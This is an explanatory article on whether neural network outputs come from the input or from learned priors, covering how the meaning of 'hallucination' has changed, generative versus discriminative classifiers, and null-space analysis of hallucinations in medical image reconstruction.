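# Telling input-driven from internally generated outputs in neural networks

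## The two sources of a network's output

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as text, a photograph or a sound recording, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training procedure sets the numbers used in that arithmetic by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. When the trained network runs, its output can depend on the current input, on what training left in those numbers, or on both, and the output alone often does not show which. A chatbot's summary of a contract may include a clause from the contract, or one that is absent from it but common in similar contracts. A scanner that uses a network to sharpen its images may show tissue that it measured, or tissue that the network added because most scans contain it.

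Where an output came from is a separate question from whether it is true. The two are easy to confuse, partly because "hallucination", the most common term in this field, has referred to each at different times.

### Weights, activations and tokens

The numbers that training sets are the network's *weights*. They stay fixed afterwards, whatever the input. The numbers that the network computes on the way from one particular input to its output are its *activations*, and these are new on every run. A very simple network that John Hopfield proposed in 1982, and that Mjolsness (1986) describes in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, shows both in one line:

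sᵢ = sgn(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ sⱼ − hᵢ)

To update unit i, the program multiplies the value sⱼ of every other unit by a connection strength Tᵢⱼ, adds up the products and subtracts a threshold hᵢ. The unit's new value is +1 if the result is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. The values s are activations, and T and h are weights. Present-day networks use smoother functions and can have billions of weights, but the distinction between activations and weights still applies.

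A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, in which every token has its own list of activations at each layer. *Attention heads* carry information between tokens. For a given position, a head computes how relevant each available position is, then adds in a mixture of their activations weighted by that relevance. This lets a patch of blue pixels, or the word "blue" forty words back, affect the model's prediction of the next word.

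The network's output at each step is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. So the probability of the t-th token has the form

p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

where x is the *context* (the text, image or audio that someone supplied), y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens the model has already produced, and θ stands for the weights. Information that training stored in θ goes by the name *parametric knowledge*.

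### The banana example

Suppose someone asks a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, "What colour is the banana?" three times, once with a photograph of a yellow banana, once with a photograph of a banana painted blue, and once with no photograph. The model answers "yellow" each time.

Most bananas in the training data were presumably yellow, so the weights make "yellow" a likely answer before the network receives any picture. This expectation is called a *prior*. The second answer is false, and the third is a mirage, a confident answer about a picture nobody supplied. The first answer is true and would get full credit when marked against the photograph, but the second run shows that the network would have given the same answer if the photograph had shown a different colour.

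An output is *input-driven* if it would have been different had the relevant content of the input been different. It is *internally generated* if its content comes from the weights, or from the network's own earlier outputs, and would stay the same through such a change. By these definitions the model generated all three answers internally, including the correct one. Truth and origin vary separately, and the single word "yellow" can fill all four combinations:

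| | "Yellow" is true of the banana | "Yellow" is false of the banana |
|---|---|---|
| Input-driven | The banana is yellow, and the model would have answered "blue" to the blue one | The banana is green, but an orange lamp makes it come out yellow in the photograph, and the answer follows the photograph |
| Internally generated | The banana is yellow, and the model answers "yellow" to any banana | The banana is blue, and the model answers "yellow" to any banana |

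*Grounding* is the degree to which a model's answers change when the input they should depend on changes. The lower left cell holds a true answer that isn't grounded, and the upper right cell holds a grounded answer that is false. A test that scores only correctness cannot distinguish the two cells on the left. This is a practical problem because most bananas in most test sets are yellow, so a model that answers "yellow" without using the input will usually be right.

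### Why the question is counterfactual

Every output depends on both the input and the weights. Even a "yellow" based closely on the photograph needs weights that map pixels to the word. Without a photograph, the answer still depends on input, because the question is input too, and "What shape is the banana?" would have produced a different reply.

Hopfield's network is a precise example of the difficulty. Suppose it stores one pattern p, a list of values +1 and −1, with every Tᵢⱼ set to pᵢpⱼ and every threshold set to zero. If the network starts from a damaged copy x of the pattern, unit i receives pᵢ × (Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ). The sum in brackets is the same for every unit, and it is positive whenever more than half of the values in x agree with p. Each unit then moves to pᵢ, and the network ends on p. If fewer than half agree, it ends on the negative of p. The input determines only whether the output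 is p or its negative, and the weights determine the rest. The output still depends on the input, because enough changes to x would reverse every value in the output.

A change to x would have altered that output if and only if it moved the agreement across the halfway mark. It is therefore useful to ask the counterfactual question of whether a specific change to x would have altered the output, but not which part of the output came from x.

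The conclusion can depend on how the input is changed. Suppose a second model answers "blue" when shown the blue banana but still answers "yellow" when there is no photograph. If it is shown the yellow banana, removing the photograph leaves its answer the same, which suggests that the photograph had no effect. Swapping in the blue banana changes the answer, which shows that the photograph's colour mattered. Both results are correct, because the context and the weights would each have produced "yellow" alone, a situation known as *overdetermination*. The choice of replacement content also matters. Even the model that calls every banana yellow might say that a photograph of a dog contains no banana, in which case its answer depends on the presence of the fruit but not on its colour.

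### When a model's own words become its input

One-word answers leave out the middle term of the formula above, the tokens y₁ to yₜ₋₁. Suppose the request is for a description of the blue banana, and the model begins "The banana is yellow and". A likely next word is "ripe". The network now processes "yellow" along with the words of the request, and if the earlier word had been "blue", the next one might have been "painted". So "ripe" depends on a word that the model itself produced from its weights. The definition of internally generated output therefore includes content from the network's own earlier outputs.

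Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses the term *snowballing* for an early poor choice of token that spoils the rest of the sequence. One of his examples, which he classifies as faulty logic, shows how this can happen. Nick has 10 apples, sells 4, eats half of the remainder and buys 2 more. The model correctly calculates that he has 3 apples after eating, but then continues as if he had 6 and answers 8 instead of 5. The final addition is correct, but the 6 it starts from comes from the model's own text, since the question implies that Nick has 3 apples at that point.

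Some experimental evidence supports the idea that this feedback matters. A translation model is usually trained to continue from correct preceding words, but in use it must continue from its own, a mismatch called *exposure bias*. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) ran experiments on three datasets with test texts from several subject areas. They concluded that exposure bias was partly to blame for hallucinated translations when the subject differed from the training material. They tested translation systems from 2020, so the size of the effect may differ in current chatbots.

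### How "hallucination" changed its meaning

*Why "Hallucination"?* (Pearson, 2024) traces the word "hallucination" in computing to two origins, one in text processing and one in image processing. In 1982 John Tait criticised FRUMP, an early text-parsing technique, for a "hallucination of matches" because it found its expected content in a text regardless of the actual words. In image processing, the word described something the designers wanted. Mjolsness was trying to build a network that would clean up noisy fingerprint images. He planned first to obtain a network that produced clean, fingerprint-like ridges from random input, a stage he called hallucination, and then to modify it so that a real, noisy print led to a clean print close to it.

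The best-known early use of "hallucinate" also describes a method that worked. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, enlarged tiny photographs of faces four to eight times in each direction, giving 16 to 64 times as many pixels. For every pixel of the large image, their program searched a collection of training faces for the one that looked most similar at low resolution around that spot, and copied its fine-detail measurements. It then computed the picture that best fitted both the copied detail and the small photograph. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," they wrote. Eyebrows and lips came out sharply although the input held little evidence of them. On miscellaneous images, mostly outdoor scenes, the same program did worse than ordinary interpolation, as one would expect if the added detail came from faces in general. *Just noise in the neurons* (Von Csefalvay,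 2025), which rejects the word for machines altogether, traces it to this paper, though Mjolsness's thesis is some fifteen years older.

In machine translation, "hallucination" again became a word for a fault. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) credits a definition to a 2017 paper by Koehn and Knowles, but according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji and colleagues, 2022), early work comparing neural with older statistical translation described the problem without using the word. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) later distinguished two prominent types: detached outputs, which are fluent but unrelated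 to the source, and oscillatory outputs, which repeat a phrase. All this work treats the defect as a lost connection between output and input, and rarely discusses whether the output is factually true.

With chatbots, falsehood became the main concern. According to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, Meta defined hallucinations as "confident statements that are not true" when it released BlenderBot 2 in 2021, and the Cambridge Dictionary added an AI sense of the word in 2023. The shift is understandable, since a chatbot often has no source document to depart from, but it means that the word alone no longer indicates where the error came from.

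Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, illustrate the resulting confusion with a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose stating in advance which reference determines whether claims are true, which part of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. This settles the Holmes case once somebody has chosen the reference, but it doesn't address where the output came from. If the reference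 is the photograph of the yellow banana, the answer "yellow" counts as true whether or not the photograph influenced it.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Researchers now commonly separate two standards that the Holmes case mixes. An output is *faithful* if it agrees with the context, and *factual* if it agrees with the world. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues gave the distinction much of its present form in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). They counted any part of a summary that the source document did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the document, for instance by calling a current candidate a former one. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that the document does not contain.

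In their example, a fine-tuned GPT model summarised a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London and referred to the "2016" election. The year is correct but appears nowhere in the article. The BBC journalist's own summary also included it, so by the strict definition the journalist hallucinated too. The model's summary also attributed the candidacy to a "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. Nobody reran the model on an altered article, but the year probably came from both the article, whose names identified the election, and the weights, which supplied its date.

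Background knowledge of this kind can improve a summary. Maynez and colleagues favoured allowing it when it is correct, but in their systems it seldom was. Trained annotators examined five summaries of each of 500 articles, four written by machine and one by a journalist. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. These figures describe models from 2020 and may not apply to current ones.

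Faithfulness is closer to the question of origin than factuality is, but it compares an output with its context, whereas grounding concerns what the output would have been with another context. The model that calls every banana yellow is perfectly faithful to a photograph of a yellow one, but its answer doesn't depend on the photograph. An output can also be unfaithful to a context it depends on. In another of Brunello's examples, the context gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 feet), and the model answers 1,083 metres. This answer is unfaithful and false, but the number evidently came from the context, because the model would very likely have answered differently if the figure in feet had been different.

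In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) ask which source drove an answer before they ask whether it is true, and find that an answer from the intended source can still be wrong. They open with the case of Air Canada, whose support chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. The real policy allowed no claims after the flight, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay. A false answer like this can arise in several ways. The correct policy may be in the context but not affect the answer. The context may contain no policy, so the model produces a plausible airline rule from its weights. Or the context may contain an outdated policy, which the model repeats accurately. Correcting the document would be enough to correct the answer only in the last case.

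## Generative and discriminative models

Knowing whether a network is generative or discriminative is not enough to tell how it combines prior and input, so it doesn't remove the need to examine answers like the Air Canada chatbot's one by one. A *discriminative* model goes directly from an input to a label. A *generative* model describes how the inputs themselves are distributed, so it can also be used to sample new ones. Neither these definitions nor the experiments support the conclusion that generative models invent their outputs and discriminative models take them from the input.

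### Bayes' rule

Let x be an input, such as a photograph, and y a label, such as "cat". A discriminative model computes p(y | x), the probability of the label given the photograph, or just picks a label. A generative model has two parts. The *likelihood* p(x | y) is the probability of getting this particular photograph if the animal is a y, and the prior p(y) is the probability of a y before anyone has looked. Bayes' rule combines them:

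p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σᵧ′ p(x | y′) p(y′)

The denominator adds up the same product for every possible label, so that the probabilities sum to one. With only two labels, it is easier to work with odds, because the denominator cancels:

p(cat | x) / p(dog | x) = [p(x | cat) / p(x | dog)] × [p(cat) / p(dog)]

Suppose an animal shelter takes in nine dogs for every cat, so the prior odds of a cat are 1 to 9. If a blurred photograph is twice as probable for a cat as for a dog, the odds become 2 × 1/9 = 2/9, and the probability of a cat is 2/11, or about 0.18. If a sharp photograph is 90 times as probable for a cat, the odds become 90 × 1/9 = 10, and the probability is 10/11, or about 0.91.

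The prior and the photograph balance when the photograph favours "cat" by 9 to 1. If it favours "cat" by less than that, the program still answers "dog". The blurred photograph raises the probability of "cat" from 0.10 with no evidence to 0.18, but the label stays the same, so by the definition in the previous section the prior has generated it internally. "Dog" is also the best available answer, since 82% of the animals in photographs like the blurred one are dogs.

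A discriminative network trained on the same shelter's photographs should also arrive at 0.18, because about 18 in 100 pictures like the blurred one show cats. But it doesn't store the 9 to 1 ratio as a separate number. If the shelter starts taking in as many cats as dogs, the operator of the generative model can change p(y) and get 0.67 for the same photograph. The discriminative network will keep giving 0.18 until somebody retrains it or corrects its odds by hand.

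### Error and sample size

For a long time, the main question about the two approaches was which makes fewer mistakes. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) showed that the answer depends on the amount of training data. The usual view had been that discriminative models do better, because modelling whole inputs is harder than classifying them.

They compared two simple classifiers that form a natural pair. Naive Bayes, the generative one, assumes that the features x₁ to xₙ of an input are independent of one another once the label is known. Its log-odds for a label T against a label F are

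Σᵢ log [p(xᵢ | T) / p(xᵢ | F)] + log [p(T) / p(F)]

and it estimates each of these probabilities by counting. Logistic regression, the discriminative one, uses

Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ + θ

and adjusts all the β's and θ together until the labels on the training data come out as well as possible. When every feature is a yes or a no, both formulas are a weighted sum plus a constant, so they can express the same classifiers. In logistic regression the prior is mixed into θ with other quantities.

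Ng and Jordan proved that with unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes. But logistic regression may need a number of training examples proportional to the number of features to get near its best performance, while naive Bayes can need only a number proportional to the logarithm of the number of features, provided that enough of the features carry information about the label. On 15 standard datasets, naive Bayes usually did better with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the number grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on datasets too small to show whether it would have done so with more data.

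Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison use redundant features to explain the difference in final error. If two features carry the same information, naive Bayes counts that information twice, whereas logistic regression can learn smaller weights for them. In the shelter example, double counting would turn 2-to-1 evidence into 4-to-1 evidence and raise the probability of a cat from 0.18 to 0.31.

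The two-stage pattern may not be as general as it first looked. Xue and Titterington challenged it with their own data and simulations in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with transformers in *Generative or Discriminative?*, training every model from scratch on nine text datasets. In models with twelve layers, the generative versions did better when data was scarce, as expected. In models with one layer, all versions performed close to chance when data was scarce, and only the discriminative one improved as the data grew.

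### Turning image generators into classifiers

Generative models of photographs became good enough for this comparison only recently, with *diffusion models*. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict the clean version, often with a caption as an extra input. To produce a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly.

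Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, used such a network to classify. They took the quality of its denoising under each label as a stand-in for p(x | y). The program adds noise to the test photograph, has the network reconstruct it once with the caption "a bad photo of a cat", once with "a bad photo of a dog" and so on, and measures how far each reconstruction is from the original. After many repetitions with different noise, it picks

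ŷ = argminᵧ E[wₜ ‖x − x̃(xₜ, y, t)‖²]

where xₜ is the photograph with noise of level t, x̃ is the reconstruction, wₜ is a weight for that noise level and E is the average over the repetitions. There is no p(y) in the formula because the experimenters assumed that all labels were equally probable. So in this generative classifier the prior over labels has no effect on the decision at all.

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested classifiers of this kind on images whose shape and texture disagree, such as a dog with the surface of a clock. *Shape bias* is the share of decisions that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. It was 99% for Imagen and 93% for Stable Diffusion, both diffusion models, and 92% for Parti, which generates an image token by token. People averaged 96%. ResNet-50, a standard discriminative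 network, scored 21%, but a much larger discriminative network trained on four billion images reached 87%.

Jaini and colleagues also ran a control that makes the gap weaker evidence for generative models than it appears. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise and added the same noise during testing. Its shape bias rose to 78%, though its average accuracy on 17 sets of unusual images fell from 56% to 43%. Noise obscures fine texture sooner than outlines, which probably accounts for much of the effect. The generative models also differed from ResNet-50 in size and training data.

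### Shortcuts

Better-controlled evidence comes from work on *shortcuts*, features that correlate with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained both kinds of classifier from scratch on five datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. Camelyon has tissue slides from three hospitals for training and from a fourth for testing. FMoW has satellite images, and CivilComments has online comments to classify as toxic or not. The table gives percentage accuracy on the group for which the shortcut fails worst or on data from the new source.

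| Dataset | Standard discriminative training | Best of four discriminative methods | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier came first every time, but by very different margins. On CelebA it beat the best alternative by half a point.

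The comments allowed a closer comparison, because the same language model can do the task either way. If the label comes after the comment, the model learns p(y | x). If the label comes first, the model learns p(x | y), and the program chooses the label that makes the comment most probable. With the same architecture and number of weights, accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% when the model learned only p(y | x), and 61.4% with the label first. Training the model to predict the comment as well as a label at the end gave 35.4%, so the improvement did not come from learning to predict text. Putting the label first also lowered accuracy on ordinary comments from 91.4% to 79.8%.

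Li and colleagues attribute the gain to what happens during training. Once a discriminative model gets most examples right through the shortcut, its error is close to zero, so little pushes it towards other features. A generative model still has to predict every word of the comment. Consistent with this explanation, the measured training signal soon vanished on most examples for the discriminative model but not for the generative one. In a simplified simulation, however, the generative method did worse on both familiar and unfamiliar data once the genuine feature became noisy enough.

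It is also unclear how far the result extends to other generative models. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) built a classifier from a model that predicts an image as tokens, from coarse to fine. It nearly matched a diffusion classifier on ordinary photographs (89.3% against 90.3%) with one eighty-ninth of the computation. On sketches it scored 34.0%, against 53.7% for the diffusion classifier, and did worse than every discriminative network they tried. They suspect that the robustness comes from training on noisy images rather than from the generative objective. That would fit the ResNet-50 control, but it can't explain the result on comments, where nobody added noise. Noisy training and the generative objective probably both matter, in different proportions for different tasks.

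Newer systems often mix the two approaches. Chen and colleagues' classifier gets part of its accuracy from extra training that raises the probability of an image under its correct label and lowers it under a wrong one, which is close to a discriminative goal. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) also adds a training method to a diffusion classifier and reports gains in accuracy, speed and robustness.

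Shortcut answers are hard to classify as input-driven or internally generated. If a network labels a bird by the water behind it, the label depends on the photograph but not on the bird. Replacing the background would change the label, but replacing the bird might not. Generative training may reduce such errors, but that concerns which part of the input the output depends on. Generative and discriminative models are harder to tell apart by how much of their output comes from the weights.

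### Discriminative networks also have priors

Suppose a discriminative network had to give the same probabilities for every input. If a fraction fₖ of the training examples have label k, and the network gives that label probability qₖ, its average loss under the usual training objective is −Σₖ fₖ log qₖ. This is smallest when every qₖ equals fₖ. For the shelter, the best constant output is 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", which is the prior.

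Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that real networks drift towards this constant answer as their inputs become less like the training data. The trend appeared across eight image and text datasets. On two image datasets, they also found that activations from unfamiliar inputs fit the learned weights poorly and shrink from layer to layer, so the output increasingly depends on the *biases*, constants that each layer adds whatever the input. Together these constants gave something close to the best constant answer. No part of the network applies Bayes' rule, but when the input is weak, the prior largely determines the output, much as it does in the shelter example. The trend has exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

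A standard classifier returns a label even for pure noise, because its probabilities have to add up to one across its labels. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) uses this fact to apply a method from research on human vision. The experimenter feeds a classifier many images of random noise, collects those that it assigns to one class, such as a particular digit, and averages them. Each collected image happens to resemble what the network responds to for that class. Averaging cancels out the accidental details and leaves an estimate of the network's template for the class. None of the noise images contained a digit, so the template comes from the weights.

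It is even possible to run a classifier backwards to make pictures. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, introduced the method that became famous as DeepDream. Unlike training, DeepDream keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The program chooses a layer, computes its activations aⱼ(x) for the current image x, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the sum of their squares:

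x ← x + η ∇ₓ ½ Σⱼ aⱼ(x)² = x + η Σⱼ aⱼ(x) ∇ₓaⱼ(x)

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel, and η sets the step size. This is *gradient ascent*. In the right-hand form, each unit's gradient is multiplied by its activation, so the units that already respond most have the most influence on the change. The program then repeats the step on the new image. Artnet News' *Google’s Artificial Brain Creates Its Own Artworks and They Are Freaky* quotes the inventors' example of a cloud that looks slightly like a bird and becomes more like one with each pass, until a detailed bird appears in the sky.

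The cloud determines where the bird appears, and the network's weights supply details such as its feathers. Mordvintsev told the art website Artnome (2018) that the experiment began as an attempt to add detail to real images, which was also Baker and Kanade's goal with faces. He said the details that appeared weren't the ones he expected. The network that produced them had been trained only to recognise things.

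### Generative models can follow their input

Muse, another image generator, showed the opposite pattern when Jaini and colleagues tried to turn it into a classifier by having it redraw a test picture under different labels. For a bottle with the texture of a bear, the redrawn images closest to the original were those for labels such as "airplane" and "truck". Muse apparently couldn't make a realistic airplane out of the bottle and returned an image very close to the input. It classified no better than chance, even though its output followed the input almost completely.

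Another of their tests shows both sources contributing to one picture. Given the well-known drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck, the generators made a right-facing rabbit when the caption specified a rabbit and a left-facing duck when it specified a duck. The drawing determined the position and pose, the caption determined the animal, and the weights supplied its appearance. Networks that reconstruct medical images similarly combine a measurement with a prior.

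Language models are generative in the strict sense. Their training fits the probability of whole texts as a product of next-token probabilities:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = Πₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Each factor, though, has the form of a discriminative classifier, with the preceding text as its input and the vocabulary as its labels. For a prompt x and an answer y, log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x). The model could also calculate the prompt's probability, but producing the answer requires only the second term. It doesn't require calculating how probable the prompt would be if each candidate answer were correct. Li and colleagues make this point about sentiment analysis, code completion and reasoning, which people currently do with language models by sampling from p(y | x).

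The order would make no difference for a perfect model of the training data, since both routes split up the same joint probability and Bayes' rule would give the same answer from either. Actual models are imperfect, and the comments experiment shows how much the order can matter. So being a generative model doesn't explain why a chatbot sometimes answers from its weights and sometimes from a document.

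### Testing a system of unknown training

Often nobody outside a company knows how it trained a system, and it may be impossible to tell from the outputs. For example, naive Bayes, a generative model, and logistic regression, a discriminative one, converge to the same classifier when the independence assumption holds and the data is unlimited. Researchers can still test for the kinds of behaviour that people associate with each approach.

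The simplest test is to weaken the input step by step. If the system's probability for "dog" drifts towards 0.9 for both blurred cats and blurred dogs, 0.9 is an estimate of its prior, wherever in the system that prior is stored. A second test changes the stated prior and keeps the evidence the same. Suppose a chatbot gives a 0.18 chance that the animal in the blurred photograph is a cat. It should move to 0.67 when the user adds that the shelter now takes in equal numbers of cats and dogs. If it stays at 0.18, it isn't using the new base rate. If it moves to 0.67, it combines prior and evidence consistently in this case, but it could have learned this from either kind of training.

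If a language model's probabilities are available, the two orders can be compared directly by scoring the label after the text and then the text after each label. If the two sets of probabilities don't agree under Bayes' rule, the model's answers depend on the direction of the question as well as on what it has learned about the subject. Images with conflicting shape and texture, or birds on the wrong background, show which part of an input determines the label. But a high shape bias doesn't show that a model is generative, because ResNet-50 reached 78% with only added noise.

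## Separating measured from filled-in content in image reconstruction

Weakening an input or swapping its background gives only indirect evidence about where an output came from. In medical imaging, engineers can often calculate the source, because they know what the scanner measured and what it left out.

A CT scanner records how much X-ray radiation gets through the body along many lines, and an MRI scanner records radio signals that correspond to wave patterns across the image. A program then reconstructs the image from these measurements. The usual model is

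y = Ax + n

where x is the list of pixel values in the true image, y is the list of measurements, n is noise, and A is a matrix that gives the contribution of every pixel to every measurement. Taking fewer measurements shortens an MRI scan and lowers the radiation dose of a CT scan, but leaves more for the program to fill in. An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown values, and an MRI scan at four times the normal speed supplies only 16,384 measurements. Infinitely many images fit them, so the program needs a prior to choose one.

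### The null space

A change d to the image leaves every measurement unchanged if Ad = 0. These changes form the *null space* of A. In the MRI example, it has 65,536 − 16,384 = 49,152 dimensions, so the image can vary in 49,152 independent ways without changing the measurements.

The smallest example has two pixels and a scanner that records only their sum, which is 10. The scanner can't register a change that raises one pixel and lowers the other by the same amount. Suppose the prior expects the image (2, 4). Its sum is 4 too low, and the closest image with the right sum adds 2 to each pixel, giving (4, 6). This splits into

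(4, 6) = (5, 5) + (−1, +1)

In the reconstruction (4, 6), the data determine the component (5, 5), because every image that fits them has an average pixel value of 5. The remainder, (−1, +1), sums to zero, so it doesn't affect the average. It comes from the prior expectation that the second pixel is 2 higher than the first.

If the true image is (7, 3), the reconstruction (4, 6) still fits the data exactly. Its error is (4, 6) − (7, 3) = (−3, +3), which lies entirely in the null space. If the true image is (4, 6), the error is zero, but the (−1, +1) component still came from the prior.

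For larger images, the split uses the *pseudoinverse* A⁺, which converts measurements into the smallest image that fits them. In the example, it gives half of the sum to each pixel. Any reconstruction x̂ can then be written as

x̂ = A⁺Ax̂ + (I − A⁺A)x̂

where I is the matrix that leaves an image unchanged. The first term is the measured component and the second is the null-space component.

Filled-in content can still depend on the measurements. A trained network might add (−1, +1) when the sum is 10 and (−3, +3) when it is 20, because brighter pairs in its training data were more uneven. But two patients who differ only in the null space produce the same y, apart from noise. The network cannot distinguish them, so the filled-in content is internally generated with respect to that difference.

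Some reconstruction programs use this split directly. A diffusion model proposes an image, and the program replaces its measured component with A⁺y and keeps the rest. A proposal of (2, 4) would become (4, 6). This correction removes any conflict with the measurements, but it can't show whether the content the model filled in is correct. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Approximate Posterior Sampling for Sparse-View and Limited-Angle CT* (Brinkmann, Schönlieb and Biguri, 2026) lists such corrections among the existing approaches, and *Physics-Guided Null-Space Diffusion with Sparse Masking for Corrective Sparse-View CT Reconstruction* (2025) presents a null-space diffusion model for CT with few X-ray angles.

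### Hallucination maps

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) separates measured from filled-in content to show where a prior has caused errors. It calls structure a hallucination only if it is both false and produced by the prior.

They defined two maps. The first is the measured component of the reconstruction minus A⁺y, which shows where the program departed from the data. The second is the reconstructed null-space component minus the true one, so it requires the true image. For the two pixels, the first map is (0, 0) and the second is (−1, +1) − (+2, −2) = (−3, +3). The second map is defined as zero wherever the program filled in nothing, so the plain answer (5, 5) counts as free of hallucination even though it differs from the true image by (−2, +2).

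The null-space component shows what the program filled in, and the second map shows whether that content was right. Correct guesses leave the second map blank, so a blank map doesn't mean that the content came from the scanner.

Bhadra and colleagues tested the maps on simulated MRI scans with a third of the usual measurements. They trained a U-Net, a common type of network for turning one image into another, on 2,500 brain images of adults, then tested it on 69 other adult images and 69 images from a dataset on epilepsy surgery in children. They compared it with two methods that don't learn from other patients: total variation, which favours images with few abrupt changes, and deep image prior, which fits an untrained network to a single scan. The table gives the median structural similarity to the true image (1 is a perfect match) within the regions that the null-space maps flagged.

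| Test images | U-Net | Total variation | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

On images of adults, the U-Net's learned prior filled in more accurate content than the other two methods. This advantage mostly disappeared on images of children, and in one example the U-Net added distinct false structures that neither of the other methods produced. The children's images also came from different scanners than the adults', so the change in patients may not be the only reason for the worse results.

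The experimenters had also disturbed the measurements in a way that A did not describe, which produced a false structure in all three reconstructions of one image. A map of the total error showed this structure, but the null-space map did not, because the prior hadn't caused it. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) compared a different detection method with these maps on threefold-accelerated MRI, and the two mostly flagged the same regions.

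### Why accuracy and stability conflict

A network can learn to restore details that the scanner barely registers, but then it may also add them where they don't belong. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, proved this for any reconstruction method, with or without a neural network. ("Kernel" is another word for null space.)

Let x be a healthy brain and d a small lesion whose effect on the measurements, ‖Ad‖, is at most a small number δ. Suppose that a program reconstructs the brain with the lesion, x + d, to within δ, and that it is stable, meaning that a change in the measurements changes the output by at most L times as much. If the program receives the measurements of the healthy brain with noise of at most δ, they differ from the measurements of x + d by at most 2δ, so the output changes by at most 2Lδ. The output is therefore within (1 + 2L)δ of the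 image with the lesion. If that distance is small compared with the lesion, the program shows a lesion that the patient doesn't have.

Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a network to reconstruct a brain image with two added drawings, Mickey Mouse and a thumb. They designed Mickey Mouse to lie in the null space, while the thumb clearly affected the measurements. When the network received measurements of the same brain without the drawings, it added Mickey Mouse but not the thumb.

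A program can avoid this mistake by reacting strongly to tiny differences in the measurements, but then it is unstable. Suppose that it reconstructs two images x and x′ to within η each, and that their measurements differ by at most η. The two outputs are at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart, so the program must amplify the difference by at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

The problem appears in the two-pixel scanner if we add a second reading equal to (first pixel − second pixel)/100. This reading is 0.04 for (7, 3) and −0.02 for (4, 6). To reconstruct both images correctly, the program has to turn a difference of 0.06 in the reading into a change of 3 in each pixel, so noise of 0.06 can make it reconstruct one image as the other. A program that ignores the second reading is stable, but it gives the same answer for both images, so it gets at least one wrong.

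The same trade-off appeared when Gottschling and colleagues trained three networks on the same images, one without noise in the measurements and two with different amounts of it. Networks trained with more noise were more stable but less accurate. In *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues analysed the trade-off for problems that have enough measurements in principle but still amplify noise.

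The conflict arises only if some of the images of interest differ greatly but have nearly the same measurements. Methods that assume images are sparse, meaning that a few large coefficients can describe them, typically avoid the conflict when A meets suitable conditions. Gottschling and colleagues also proved that hallucinations occur with nonzero probability under random noise, but this doesn't show how often they occur in real patients.

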